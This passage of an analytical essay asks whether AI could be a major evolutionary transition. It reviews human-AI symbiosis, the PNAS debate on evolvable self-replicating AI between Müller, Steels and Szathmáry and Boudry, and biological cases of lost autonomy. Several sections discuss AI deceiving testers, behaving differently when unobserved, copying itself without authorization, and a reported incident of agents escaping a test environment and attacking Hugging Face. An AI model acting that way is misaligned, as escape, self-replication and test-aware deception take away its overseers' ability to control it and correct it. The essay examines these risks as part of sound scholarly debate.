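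When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly itself, the entropy of the whole system fell and the mutual information between user and machine remained high. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the two acting as a cohesive unit. But they had set the strong influence themselves, so the result shows only that the measures can detect a close connection if real users and chatbots have one. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data, and plan to do so through user studies.

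They also found a setting that they call parasitic. The machine's state became more predictable, and information flowed mainly from the user to the machine. The machine barely influenced the user, which is almost the reverse of the vicious circle they began with. But a biological parasite harms its host, and these measures do not show that the user is harmed, since information could also flow one way when a biographer interviews a willing subject.

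The players in the game do not reproduce, so even a perfectly calibrated version could not show that people and chatbots had become a unit of selection, though it could measure how closely their behaviour was connected and whether that connection grew over time.

### Would the composite have one mind?

Shi (2026) describes *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's theory rather than a rebuttal. Shi argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one, and that people and AI could think together more closely without becoming a new unit of selection.

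The article distinguishes five levels of integration. People already use AI as a tool, which is the first level, and commonly let it organize information for them, which is the second. The third level, stable routines in which each partner's next step depends on the other, is emerging. The fourth, a shared history that shapes what both do later, is possible with current agents. At the fifth, person and machine would jointly maintain memories of events and use them for many purposes, and the person could still correct them. Shi says nobody has established a case of the fifth level.

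Shared memory is one way to test whether a person and an AI assistant have become a single individual. If both keep track of a family quarrel, the person's recollection should change the assistant's record, and what the assistant retrieves should measurably change how the person later remembers the quarrel. The shared memory should also affect other activities, such as planning a visit. Dependence alone would not be enough, since a driver may be unable to find the way without a navigation system and still have a separate mind.

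This weakens one of the early signs in the 2025 essay. Growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions may make a person less able to survive or act independently, but by itself it isn't evidence of a shared mind or a shared line of descent.

### A longer history of symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google according to the Berkman Klein Center, makes a much broader claim in the chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* published as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He argues that AI is a major transition because it forms new partnerships between people and machines that can predict more than either could alone. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future.

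He extends Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list with several steps from human history. Farming made people, animals and plants depend on one another. Cities added machines and a finer division of labour. Coal-burning engines supplied enough energy for populations to grow enormously, and electricity connected distant places much as a nerve net connects the parts of an animal. In his view, earlier electronic controls resembled reflexes, while AI adds complex predictors that resemble brains and will soon outnumber people.

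Agüera y Arcas also thinks transitions are speeding up because better learners can more easily produce even better ones. But he has added several steps from the last few thousand years to a list that otherwise covers billions, which would make the pace appear to rise whatever the cause. In an interview, Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, he says that symbiosis of this kind happens all the time, and gives the example of termites and the gut organisms that help them eat wood. If so, showing that AI is a symbiosis is not enough to show that it is a major transition. He also requires that the consequences be momentous on a planetary scale, which again raises the problem of measuring importance.

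His best evidence is people's dependence on technology. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food. He also imagines a nuclear explosion high above the United States that destroys most electronic equipment. The Pirahã would hardly notice. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, the country could have coped, but today he expects mass death would quickly follow.

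This is a loss of independent survival, and probably a large one. But it does not meet the first criterion on his list, the loss of independent reproduction, because New York families still have their own children and can raise them in another city. The dependence he describes also came mostly from electricity, before modern AI. To show that AI adds another transition, he would need evidence of what people could no longer do if the power stayed on and only the AI stopped working.

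## The claim that self-reproducing AI would be the next transition

Of the kinds of AI that Rainey considered, only reproducing AI would have a line of descent separate from people's. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that such AI may soon exist. Their paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, carries some authority because Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions.

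Others had made similar arguments earlier. In 2016 Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued that digital information can be copied accurately and recombined almost without limit, and that it could bring about a transition comparable to the origins of DNA and language. They thought this information might compete with living things or merge with them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote about selection among AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine*, he claims that natural selection will give AI systems the drives typical of evolved creatures, including self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources.

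### Breeders and ecosystems

The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reproduces the PNAS paper's definition of evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". A component could be a prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives. A learning rule is the procedure by which a model adjusts itself during training. Learning alone does not make a system evolvable, because Lewontin's three conditions apply to a population of versions, not to a single system.

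Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and versions become common because they are good at spreading.

Much of their evidence about ecosystems comes from simulations, which The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built a digital world called Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave the programs no goal, and they were far too simple to plan anything. Parasites still evolved that left out the demanding steps of copying and used a neighbour's instructions instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and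 cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs.

Selection can also stall when no one chooses which variants reproduce. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes 24 runs of a simulation in which tiny neural networks spread across a grid with no set objective. In one run, living cells filled the grid, few died, and they settled into stable colonies. In another, cells kept dying and the survivors' descendants replaced them, which preserved a variety of lineages.

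Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeding less dangerous than an open ecosystem, but not safe. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, selecting AI for cognitive ability may make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control. AI could do harm without being more intelligent than people, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals. An AI system that reproduced efficiently would also eventually use resources that people need.

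They warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen quickly. Suppose there are a million unwanted copies of a program, 1,000 of them hard to detect. Each search removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones. After one search, the hard-to-detect copies make up about 5 percent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply back to a million before each new search, that share rises to 71 percent after the second search and 99 percent after the third.

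The paper's conclusion that human control over reproduction must be absolute goes further than its argument supports. Control can be imperfect as long as it removes copies faster than they multiply. Suppose copies multiply tenfold between searches, and each search removes 95 percent of them, even among those that are hard to detect. A thousand copies would fall to 50, recover only to 500 before the next search, and die out over repeated searches. Similarly, health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody.

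### Borrowing parts from unrelated lineages

Biological evolution mostly has to wait for useful mutations. If a function needed 20 exact letters of DNA and no partial version helped, a blind search would have to cover about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. A bacterium can avoid that search by picking up a working gene from a different lineage. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains that antibiotic resistance spreads this way, and that AI could do something similar with software.

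This could work because unrelated programs often use the same programming languages, so code written for one can run in another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that a language model could identify a function it lacked and search for existing code that supplied it. They compare this to cancer, in which tumour cells use developmental programs already in the body's genome.

Some digital parts are harder to transfer. An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large model behaves without retraining the whole model. Developers share adapters and also merge models by combining the models' numbers. But an adapter normally works only with the model it was made for, so adapters spread more like genes within a species than genes that cross between species.

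Directed changes of this kind could make AI evolve much faster than living things, especially if systems also pass on what they learn. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". The results so far are mixed. Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, bred adapters by their measured success and found that this did no better than ordinary training, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Sometimes breeding made the results worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that agents can now revise their own prompts, memory and even code, but that most of these self-improvement loops soon level off. Rapid evolution may still come later, but these findings are reasons not to assume it will.

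### Would replacing humans be a major transition?

Szathmáry warned in his institute's announcement that people may witness a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would not be a major transition by his own earlier criteria. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes the 1995 rule that units which replicated independently before a transition can replicate only as parts of something larger after it. Mammals spread after most dinosaurs died out, but the dinosaurs did not become parts of mammals, and none of Szathmáry's lists of major transitions includes the event. Domination would meet the rule only if people could no longer reproduce outside a larger unit that included the AI, and a parasite can dominate its host without any such change.

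The PNAS paper has a better argument about changes among AI systems themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper argues that AI is becoming more complex, that adapters and recipes for merging models are changing how systems inherit traits, and that teams of agents are starting to work as larger units.

The teams come closest here to being a new individual, but not very close. A team that software assembles for one job and then dissolves leaves no offspring. If a developer saved a team's design, copied it with small changes and kept the designs that worked best, the teams would have offspring of a sort. Even then, anybody could still run the models outside the team.

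The change in heredity more easily fits the part of Szathmáry's theory about information, and self-reproducing AI could meet that criterion without creating a new individual. Brooks is unconvinced even by this, because growth in complexity and changes in organization also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. He thinks an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify, as would a human–machine symbiosis that formed a new kind of individual.

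Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest the name "Life 2.0", which probably describes their scenario better than "major transition" does. The first transition on the 1995 list is the move of already replicating molecules into compartments. AI that started to reproduce without people would resemble the first appearance of those molecules, and it might go through transitions of its own much later. Müller and his colleagues admit that two thresholds remain, since people still maintain the machines AI runs on and companies' deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

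### Boudry's answer: domesticated, not feral

Boudry replied in May 2026 in Quillette, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and at greater length on his own site. PNAS published a condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July. He agrees that blind natural selection could produce selfish machines. He considers this a better reason for concern than the usual argument that an intelligent system will protect itself because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. But he objects that AI has never undergone that sort of selection.

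In the long version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that companies, customers and regulators all favour obedient and helpful systems, sometimes to the point of flattery, and that greater ability does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Decades of selection for skill made chess programs far better than any human player but no harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

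Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already objected that control over AI is not centralized. Anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may want things that its developer tried to prevent. Boudry responds that breeding doesn't require central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a central plan. Their different preferences led to many breeds, so a variety of users may make AI less likely to evolve towards one selfish type.

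He applies the same reasoning to users with bad intentions. If somebody breeds AI for fraud or addictive conversation, the harm comes from a human purpose, as with the design of cigarettes. He thinks calling the resulting AI "selfish" adds nothing, just as it adds nothing to say that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

Boudry also doubts that uncontrolled AI would end the world if it did appear. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither has won permanently. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction, but he expects that people facing feral AI would have obedient AI to help them.

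His account of who does the selecting is convincing for systems that companies train and release. The chess example is much weaker support for it, because a chess program can affect only the position on a board, and getting better at chess gives it no new ways to influence the people who run it. An AI agent that can write software and send messages does gain new ways to influence them as it improves, whether or not it wants to dominate.

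People can also select for evasion without intending to. Farmers who pull up every weed they can recognize leave behind the ones that look most like the crop, and some weeds have come to resemble rice or wheat in this way. The farmers did the selecting, as Boudry would insist, but they made the weeds harder to spot.

### The authors' reply and what remains in dispute

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, much as a breeder judges an animal by its appearance. This makes rare failures easy to miss in testing. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99 percent chance of finding no failures, but a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred.

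Boudry accepts that this is a risk. Boudry also responds in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a wolf's behaviour in front of a breeder was probably a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, whereas an AI system that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently when it isn't.

They disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues think the ability to deceive gives an AI system leverage over people, whether that ability evolved or emerged during training. Boudry replies that a moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from deception because surviving helps it spread its genes, whereas fooling people has no effect on a language model's future copies. He thinks the model is only continuing a story in which deception makes sense. He adds that companies select against such behaviour by retraining models when they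 notice it.

This is less clear during development. Companies release models that pass their safety tests and hold back or retrain those that don't. A model that misbehaved only outside the tests would therefore be more likely to reach users than one that misbehaved during them, and its developer might build the next version from it. Retraining removes only the deception that somebody detects. Whether such selection has a noticeable effect depends on how much the tests miss and how reliably one version passes its faults on to the next. Boudry is right that a few striking examples of deceptive behaviour do not show that it has such an effect.

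In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. They conclude that, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm. For example, opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed many people. He allows that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may be a special case.

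Boudry differs fairly little from Müller and colleagues on policy. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents and says it is plausible that some will get loose eventually. They disagree about how close AI is to that point. In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the Covid virus, unlike any AI system, came from a lineage with a very long history of natural selection in animals. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant the comparison as a lesson about regulating known dangers in time.

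### Who decides what gets copied today?

Brooks thinks modern AI already meets the conditions for evolution, because models differ, people copy them, and the better ones are more likely to spread. Lewontin's conditions do not require anything to copy itself without help, and the RNA that evolved in Spiegelman's experiments needed an enzyme that the researchers supplied. By this standard, Müller, Steels, Szathmáry and Boudry could all agree that AI evolves to some degree, and the main question is who controls the process.

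The evidence for variation is plentiful. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt repeatedly change the wording of prompts and keep those that produce better answers. AutoML-Zero rediscovered central ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write variations on a program, tests them and builds on the better ones.

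The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this process to the agents themselves. It picks one agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. If it works, it can join the archive and later become a parent. The agents get better at writing code, so they may also get better at changing themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry view this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and that the tests largely determine which agents have offspring.

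| System or practice | What varies | Who decides which variants people or programs copy |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt | Prompts | Researchers, through the test they choose |
| AutoML-Zero | Short learning programs | Researchers, through the test they choose |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Users, who define what counts as a good solution |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | Researchers, through programming tests |
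| Open-weight models | Adapters and modified models | Many separate developers and users |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Nobody, once the simulation starts |

Open-weight models are the hardest case for Boudry, because users each decide which model to run and nobody controls which models spread as a result. A modified model might spread because it is cheap to run or because people grow attached to it, even if most of them would prefer that such models did not become common. This still differs from Tierra, because every copy depends on somebody wanting to run it.

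Reproduction is the condition with the most disputed evidence. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* describes a meeting at which three prominent scientists tried to persuade its author, a biologist, that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author replied that computers would first have to replicate without any human intervention and get steadily better at it. Self-improvement is different from replication, because a program can become much more capable without copying itself.

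In April, the PNAS paper acknowledged that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. By July, Müller and colleagues wrote that current systems had "already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting", citing a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues. They added that systems had copied themselves without authorization in later experiments. The two statements are compatible if "full" self-replication means more than producing a running copy. A lineage needs copies that make further copies, with inherited differences, and it needs continued access to computers. Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying observed so far is not a result of evolution but could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

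The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests separately for the skills that self-replication would require, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. In 2025 it found that models were rapidly improving at many of those skills in simplified settings. It still considered a real-world attempt at self-replication unlikely to succeed. The models it tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. In these tests, people decide when a model runs and whether any copy continues.

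A reader of Boudry's second essay cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed. The incident was a serious failure of control and weakens any claim that AI under human selection will stay where people put it. It would also have been a step in evolution only if the agents had left copies that inherited their differences and reproduced in turn.

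### Controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to interrupt the evolutionary process at several points. People would have to give approval before an AI system could deploy or host itself. Because adapters and merged models carry heritable traits, developers would record where they came from and review them before use. Routine tests would put deceptive versions at a disadvantage, so that they left fewer copies. They also recommend licences, audits, staged releases and ways for people to override a system.

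Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't apply such rules unless they can tell when a system has become evolvable. They propose asking whether a system can become a lineage, and suggest checking for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass on.
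- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a test, the market or success at avoiding removal.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

Checking systems against the list would catch cases that a test of ability might miss, because even a program of limited ability could form a Darwinian population if it multiplied and its copies differed. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. That agent has variation and lasting changes, but it never multiplies, so it is not a Darwinian population, however capable it becomes.

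Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent and to be able to revoke any version. This is feasible when a company runs the model on its own computers. It is much harder for open-weight models, because thousands of people may already have copies on private machines, and the developer cannot delete those copies.

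## Do the parts always lose autonomy?

Forecasts of a global brain, or of a merger between people and machines, often rely on the history of cells. The argument is that cells once lived alone and now serve bodies, so people might also give up their independence to something larger. This assumes that parts generally lose autonomy in a transition. The main theories differ on that, partly because they deal with different kinds of autonomy.

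### What the theories claim

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry focused on reproductive autonomy and treated its loss as a common feature of transitions rather than a requirement. West and colleagues require it, so under their definition the parts always lose reproductive autonomy, but only because cases where they keep it don't count as transitions.

Turchin's colleagues were thinking of autonomy in behaviour. Joslyn reasoned that once a new system has formed, the total freedom is divided between the parts and the whole, and he called this distribution "a crucial question". He didn't say how to measure it, but a small example can illustrate the idea. Suppose ten villagers each decide every morning whether to work in the fields or on a defensive wall, which gives 1,024 arrangements. A chief then starts setting how many work on the wall and lets the villagers decide who goes. If he asks for five,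 they can still choose among 252 arrangements. If he asks for ten, they have no choice. If he instead assigns each person by name, he alone chooses among all 1,024 arrangements.

The village can do the same 1,024 things under any of these rules, which differ only in how they distribute the choice. The village may also gain possibilities, since ten people who turn up on the same day can lift a beam that no one could move alone. Joslyn wrote only that the freedom of the whole may increase, whereas Principia Cybernetica's *Metaphysics* presents greater overall freedom as a result of every metasystem transition. Neither claim implies that the parts also become freer.

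The parts may also gain autonomy when they come under the control of a larger whole. Sharov held that control always changes the parts so that the whole performs better. Such changes don't necessarily leave the parts with fewer options. For example, a state that teaches its clerks to read for its own purposes also enables them to read whatever they like.

### Turchin's argument from cells

Turchin wrote that modern nations tended to regulate their citizens' behaviour ever more rigidly, and that people felt they were turning into standardized parts. He saw a basic contradiction between including people in a larger whole and preserving them as free, creative individuals. But he thought it could be resolved, because integration had already succeeded at other levels. Cells that join to form a body continue to exchange matter with their surroundings and to divide, and the body's life arises from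 these functions. Turchin thought the corresponding human function was the creative act of free will, and that an integrated society should therefore preserve it.

His description of cells is only partly right. Most human nerve cells never divide once they have formed. Other cells keep dividing, but this doesn't give them reproductive autonomy, because all their descendants die with the body.

Many cells are also programmed to die. In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die, which separates the fingers. Biology as Poetry's textbook page *Greater size problems in multicellularity* draws on work by Michod and colleagues to list a germ line and programmed cell death among the adaptations that limit conflict within a body. Programmed death can remove cells that the body no longer needs or that have stopped cooperating. Cancer may result when these controls fail.

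Cells in a body have also lost the ability to survive on their own. They still take in food and oxygen, as Turchin said, but they depend on the blood to deliver both. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* defines obligate multicellularity as the condition in which cells can no longer survive and reproduce independently.

Turchin's argument holds up better for simpler organisms. In the smaller colonies of the volvocine algae, a group of freshwater green algae, every cell can reproduce, but in *Volvox*, which forms much larger colonies, most cells never do. So joining a group did not by itself take away these cells' reproductive autonomy. Michod (2007), in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, describes stages in which groups form first, some cells then give up reproduction for the benefit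 of the group, and cells specialize further as groups get larger. He hypothesizes that trade-offs drive the later stages, because a cell that puts its resources into one function has less left for another. Plant cells also keep more of this autonomy than the cells of most animals do. A gardener can grow a whole willow from a twig, so cells in an ordinary branch can still grow into a new tree.

Even where cells do keep dividing, the analogy supports a weaker conclusion than Turchin wanted. A body restricts cell division to the times and places where it needs new cells. A society built on the same principle would preserve the creativity that was useful to it and suppress the rest. Turchin could reply that nobody can know in advance which creative acts will be useful. That is a reasonable argument for leaving people free, but it depends on how discovery works, and the analogy with cells doesn't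 support it.

### Simpler cells in more complex bodies

If a body takes over functions that a cell once performed alone, the cell might lose the structures it used for them. The biologist Daniel McShea tested this in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (2002) by comparing the cells of animals and land plants with protists, which are mostly single-celled relatives of both. His *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015) reports the numbers and sets out a wider theory.

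McShea counted the types of part inside each cell, using published descriptions and electron microscope pictures. He assumed that every cell had a standard set of common parts, such as mitochondria, unless a description said otherwise, and counted only types beyond that set. Because it is often unclear where one part of a cell ends and another begins, he used four increasingly broad definitions of a part. The table gives the average count under each definition and, in brackets, the number of cell types and species sampled. Choanoflagellates are close relatives of animals that live alone or in simple colonies, and chlorophytes are green algae related to land plants.

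| What counts as a part | Animal cells (30) | Choanoflagellates (5) | Land plant cells (18) | Chlorophytes (10) | Protists (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically separate bodies | 0.36 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Also structures that differ in composition | 1.50 | 2.80 | 2.22 | 3.51 | 3.73 |
| Also structures that differ in shape | 2.39 | 3.98 | 2.22 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Also doubtful cases | 2.77 | 4.60 | 2.44 | 3.90 | 5.54 |

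Under the broadest definition, animal cells had half as many additional part types as protists. The differences between protists and either group of multicellular organisms are unlikely to be due to chance. The only opposite result is in the top row, where the choanoflagellates had no separate bodies beyond the standard set and the animal cells had a few.

The percentage difference in total complexity is smaller than it appears from these figures, because they leave out the standard set. If that set had ten members, the totals for animal cells and protists would be about 12.8 and 15.5, a difference of 18 percent. The 30 kinds of animal cell also all descend from the same transition to multicellular life, so they are not 30 independent tests. The study covers two transitions, one in animals and one in land plants. The published descriptions may also be uneven, because a biologist describing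 a protist is describing a whole organism and may mention every structure, while one describing a muscle cell may concentrate on how it contracts.

There is some evidence of the same pattern at the next level up. Bryozoans are small aquatic animals that live in colonies of connected individuals. McShea reports that in colonies whose members differ more from one another, each member has fewer types of anatomical part on average.

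He interprets the loss of parts as a shift of autonomy upwards, in which the whole becomes more flexible and its parts become more like components of a machine. He says selection might favour this because simpler parts take fewer resources, and because parts that can act for their own advantage are dangerous to the whole. But a body needs some cells that can divide, so it can't make all its cells completely machine-like, and it remains vulnerable to cancer. On this account, the ability to divide, which Turchin cited as evidence of harmony between cell and body, is a risk that the body has to accept.

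McShea admits that there is no positive evidence yet for the explanation based on saving resources, and that biologists would need a way to measure autonomy before they could test the wider idea. Counting part types is a poor substitute, because a scavenging white blood cell could have fewer part types than a free-living alga and still do more things.

### Lineages that went back

Some transitions have reversed. According to *Evolution of Multicellular Complexity in The Dictyostelid Social Amoebas*, some lineages have lost multicellularity entirely. Several lineages of sweat bees descend from ancestors that lived in colonies with workers, but their females now nest alone. McShea cites his 2007 study with Jonathan Marcot, which found as many decreases as increases in the number of levels of organization.

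Whether a transition can be reversed seems to depend on which abilities the parts have kept. In many social sweat bees, workers can still mate and lay eggs, so a female that leaves the colony can found her own lineage. No ant species is known to have returned to a fully solitary life. Some ant species have lost their workers, but they live as parasites in the colonies of other ants. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's idea of contingent irreversibility would explain the difference, because mutations may destroy an ability that a lineage no longer uses.

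The reversals show that parts that live in a group, even one with a division of labour, do not always lose their autonomy permanently. They are not evidence against the narrower claim that parts rarely recover after losing both reproductive autonomy and the ability to survive independently, because the bees had not completely lost either.

### Why people remain ambivalent members

Human societies are the hardest case because they control their members extensively without making them sterile. Turchin considered society a superorganism, while William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour based on feedback, denied that societies control anyone, since a society has no unified goal and no perceptions of its own. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, by Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell (1995), takes a position between these two. It defines social control more loosely,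 as any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their society than they otherwise would.

They thought the main obstacle to a human transition was the similarity of the parts. Similar individuals need the same resources and so tend to compete. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall to avoid one another's shade, and all end up with heavier trunks but no more sunlight on average. A forest of short trees would do better, but the first tall tree would shade the rest. Free-riders threaten a cooperative human group in the same way.

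Shared control can prevent this. In a body, it comes from nearly identical genes. In human groups, Heylighen and Campbell thought it came mainly from culture, helped by people's tendency to adopt majority beliefs. Suppose 60 percent of a group's adults hold a belief, and each child adopts the majority view of three adults chosen at random. About 65 percent of the next generation will hold the belief, and about 97 percent will after five generations. In a neighbouring group that starts at 40 percent, the belief will fall to about 3 percent over the same period. Selection can then act between the groups, because they differ greatly from each other while the members of each mostly agree. Beliefs that promote cooperation can spread with the groups that hold them.

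Yet the members of each group continue to have their own children, so they still compete with one another. Heylighen and Campbell concluded that people are "profoundly ambivalent" social animals, torn between the group's interests and their own. Loyalty to a small group can also harm a larger one, as when colleagues cover up one another's bad work. Heylighen and Campbell described four controls that limit these conflicts, none of which is enough alone.

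| Control | How it restrains people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | Neighbours and colleagues punish or shun offenders | Members of large groups do not all know one another |
| Internalized restraint | People follow moral or religious rules even when nobody is watching | Beliefs diverge in large, mixed populations |
| Law | Officials enforce written rules | Officials cannot watch everybody, and may serve themselves |
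| Markets | Competition makes it unprofitable to ask too much | Booms and crashes, and a need for other controls to enforce contracts |

All four mainly restrict behaviour, so people still compete through their separate families. Heylighen and Campbell therefore rejected Turchin's comparison with an organism. They also doubted his forecast of a world government, because there are no rival worlds for selection to act on.

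### Stalled, complete or still under way?

Biologists have described this mixed condition in several ways. Stephen Stearns titled a 2007 article *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* The continuing competition that Heylighen and Campbell described could explain such a stall. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 17* holds that human evolution has all the hallmarks of a major transition but is incomplete, because selection within groups is only suppressed. *Evolution and sustainability* reports recent proposals that the transition is partial or ongoing. By contrast, *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* holds that a transition has occurred once selection between groups dominates selection within them, and that human evolution probably qualifies.

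These writers could agree on nearly all the facts about people today and still disagree, because "stalled" and "ongoing" are claims about a trend. We can't tell from a description of one century which claim is right, or rule out Okasha's suggestion that partial cooperation is stable.

The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood do claim a trend in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), their review of research on how genes and culture have shaped each other. They conclude that culture has more potential than genes to adapt people to their circumstances and that its role is growing. Spectacles, for example, spread much faster than genes for better eyesight could, and they weaken selection for such genes. They argue that because culture acts mainly through organized groups, a transition in inheritance from genes to culture entails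 a transition in individuality from the person to the cultural group.

This last step is doubtful. The spectacles came from organized crafts and trade, but they spread from one society to another without either society having offspring. If a useful practice can spread by imitation, it can succeed even if the group where it began does not. Language, for example, is a new form of inheritance that arose without creating a new individual.

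In 2025 Waring and Wood published a mathematical version of the theory in *BioScience*, and its preprint is titled *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* reports their view that people's survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health systems than on their own intelligence or genes, and that people may evolve into societal superorganisms. According to ScienceAlert, Waring illustrates the idea by asking whether a person's genes or country of residence matters more for how their life turns out.

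For many outcomes, the answer to Waring's question is probably the country, but people can change countries. Someone who moves from a country with poor hospitals to one with good hospitals gets most of the benefit, whereas a liver cell cannot move to a healthier body on its own. The answer is good evidence that people depend on some society, but not that they are parts of a particular one.

### What people have lost, and how to measure it

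The clearest loss is the ability to survive independently. Heylighen and Campbell point out that specialists neglect most of their own needs, so a blacksmith or scribe depends on other people more than a hunter does. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* dates the decisive change to the start of grain farming, when individuality in relation to the group was "fundamentally altered". Disasters give a rough measure of how dependent people are now, because they show how long households can manage when outside supplies stop.

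People in complex societies have lost behavioural autonomy in some ways and gained it in others. A factory worker has to keep hours that would be unfamiliar to a forager, pay taxes and send the children to school. But the same worker may be able to choose among hundreds of occupations, travel to another continent or read books from many centuries. McShea speculates that life in complex societies may have made people simpler and less flexible, or that people may have kept abilities they no longer need for survival and now use them for science and art.

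Researchers could test this by measuring how well a person's group and occupation predict what that person does all day. In the village example, the chief's order would fully predict what a villager does if he had assigned that villager by name, but would predict much less if the villager could swap places with a neighbour. If such predictions became steadily more accurate over the generations, people would be losing behavioural autonomy even if they were permitted more occupations.

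People have largely kept their reproductive autonomy. Governments have sometimes limited family size, and slave owners controlled whether enslaved people could marry or keep their children, but no society has turned most of its members into a permanently sterile caste. Contraception has given many people more control over whether to have children, so they have smaller families by choice, without losing the ability to have more.

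To find out whether groups are replacing people as the units of selection, researchers would have to compare the differences between groups with the differences within them. Suppose two societies are the same size, people average two surviving children in one and three in the other, and the variance in family size within each society is 2. The variance between the societies is then 0.25, or 11 percent of the total. If the averages moved to one and four, and the variance within each society fell to 0.5, the share between societies would rise to 82 percent. A long-term rise of this kind would support Waring and Wood's theory, provided that the differences came from inherited customs.

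Even 82 percent would not settle the matter, because the societies might differ only in their housing or wages. Migrants provide a better test. If people who left their society could raise few surviving children anywhere else, they would depend on that society to reproduce, much as a cell depends on its body. But demographers commonly find that immigrants' family sizes move towards those of the new country, often within a generation or two.

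## Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile workers as models for humans under AI

People have kept most of their reproductive autonomy so far, so anyone forecasting that they will lose it to AI has to draw on other species. The obvious candidates are mitochondria, farm animals and worker insects. In each case one party gained control over another's reproduction, but how it gained control and what happened to the controlled party differed.

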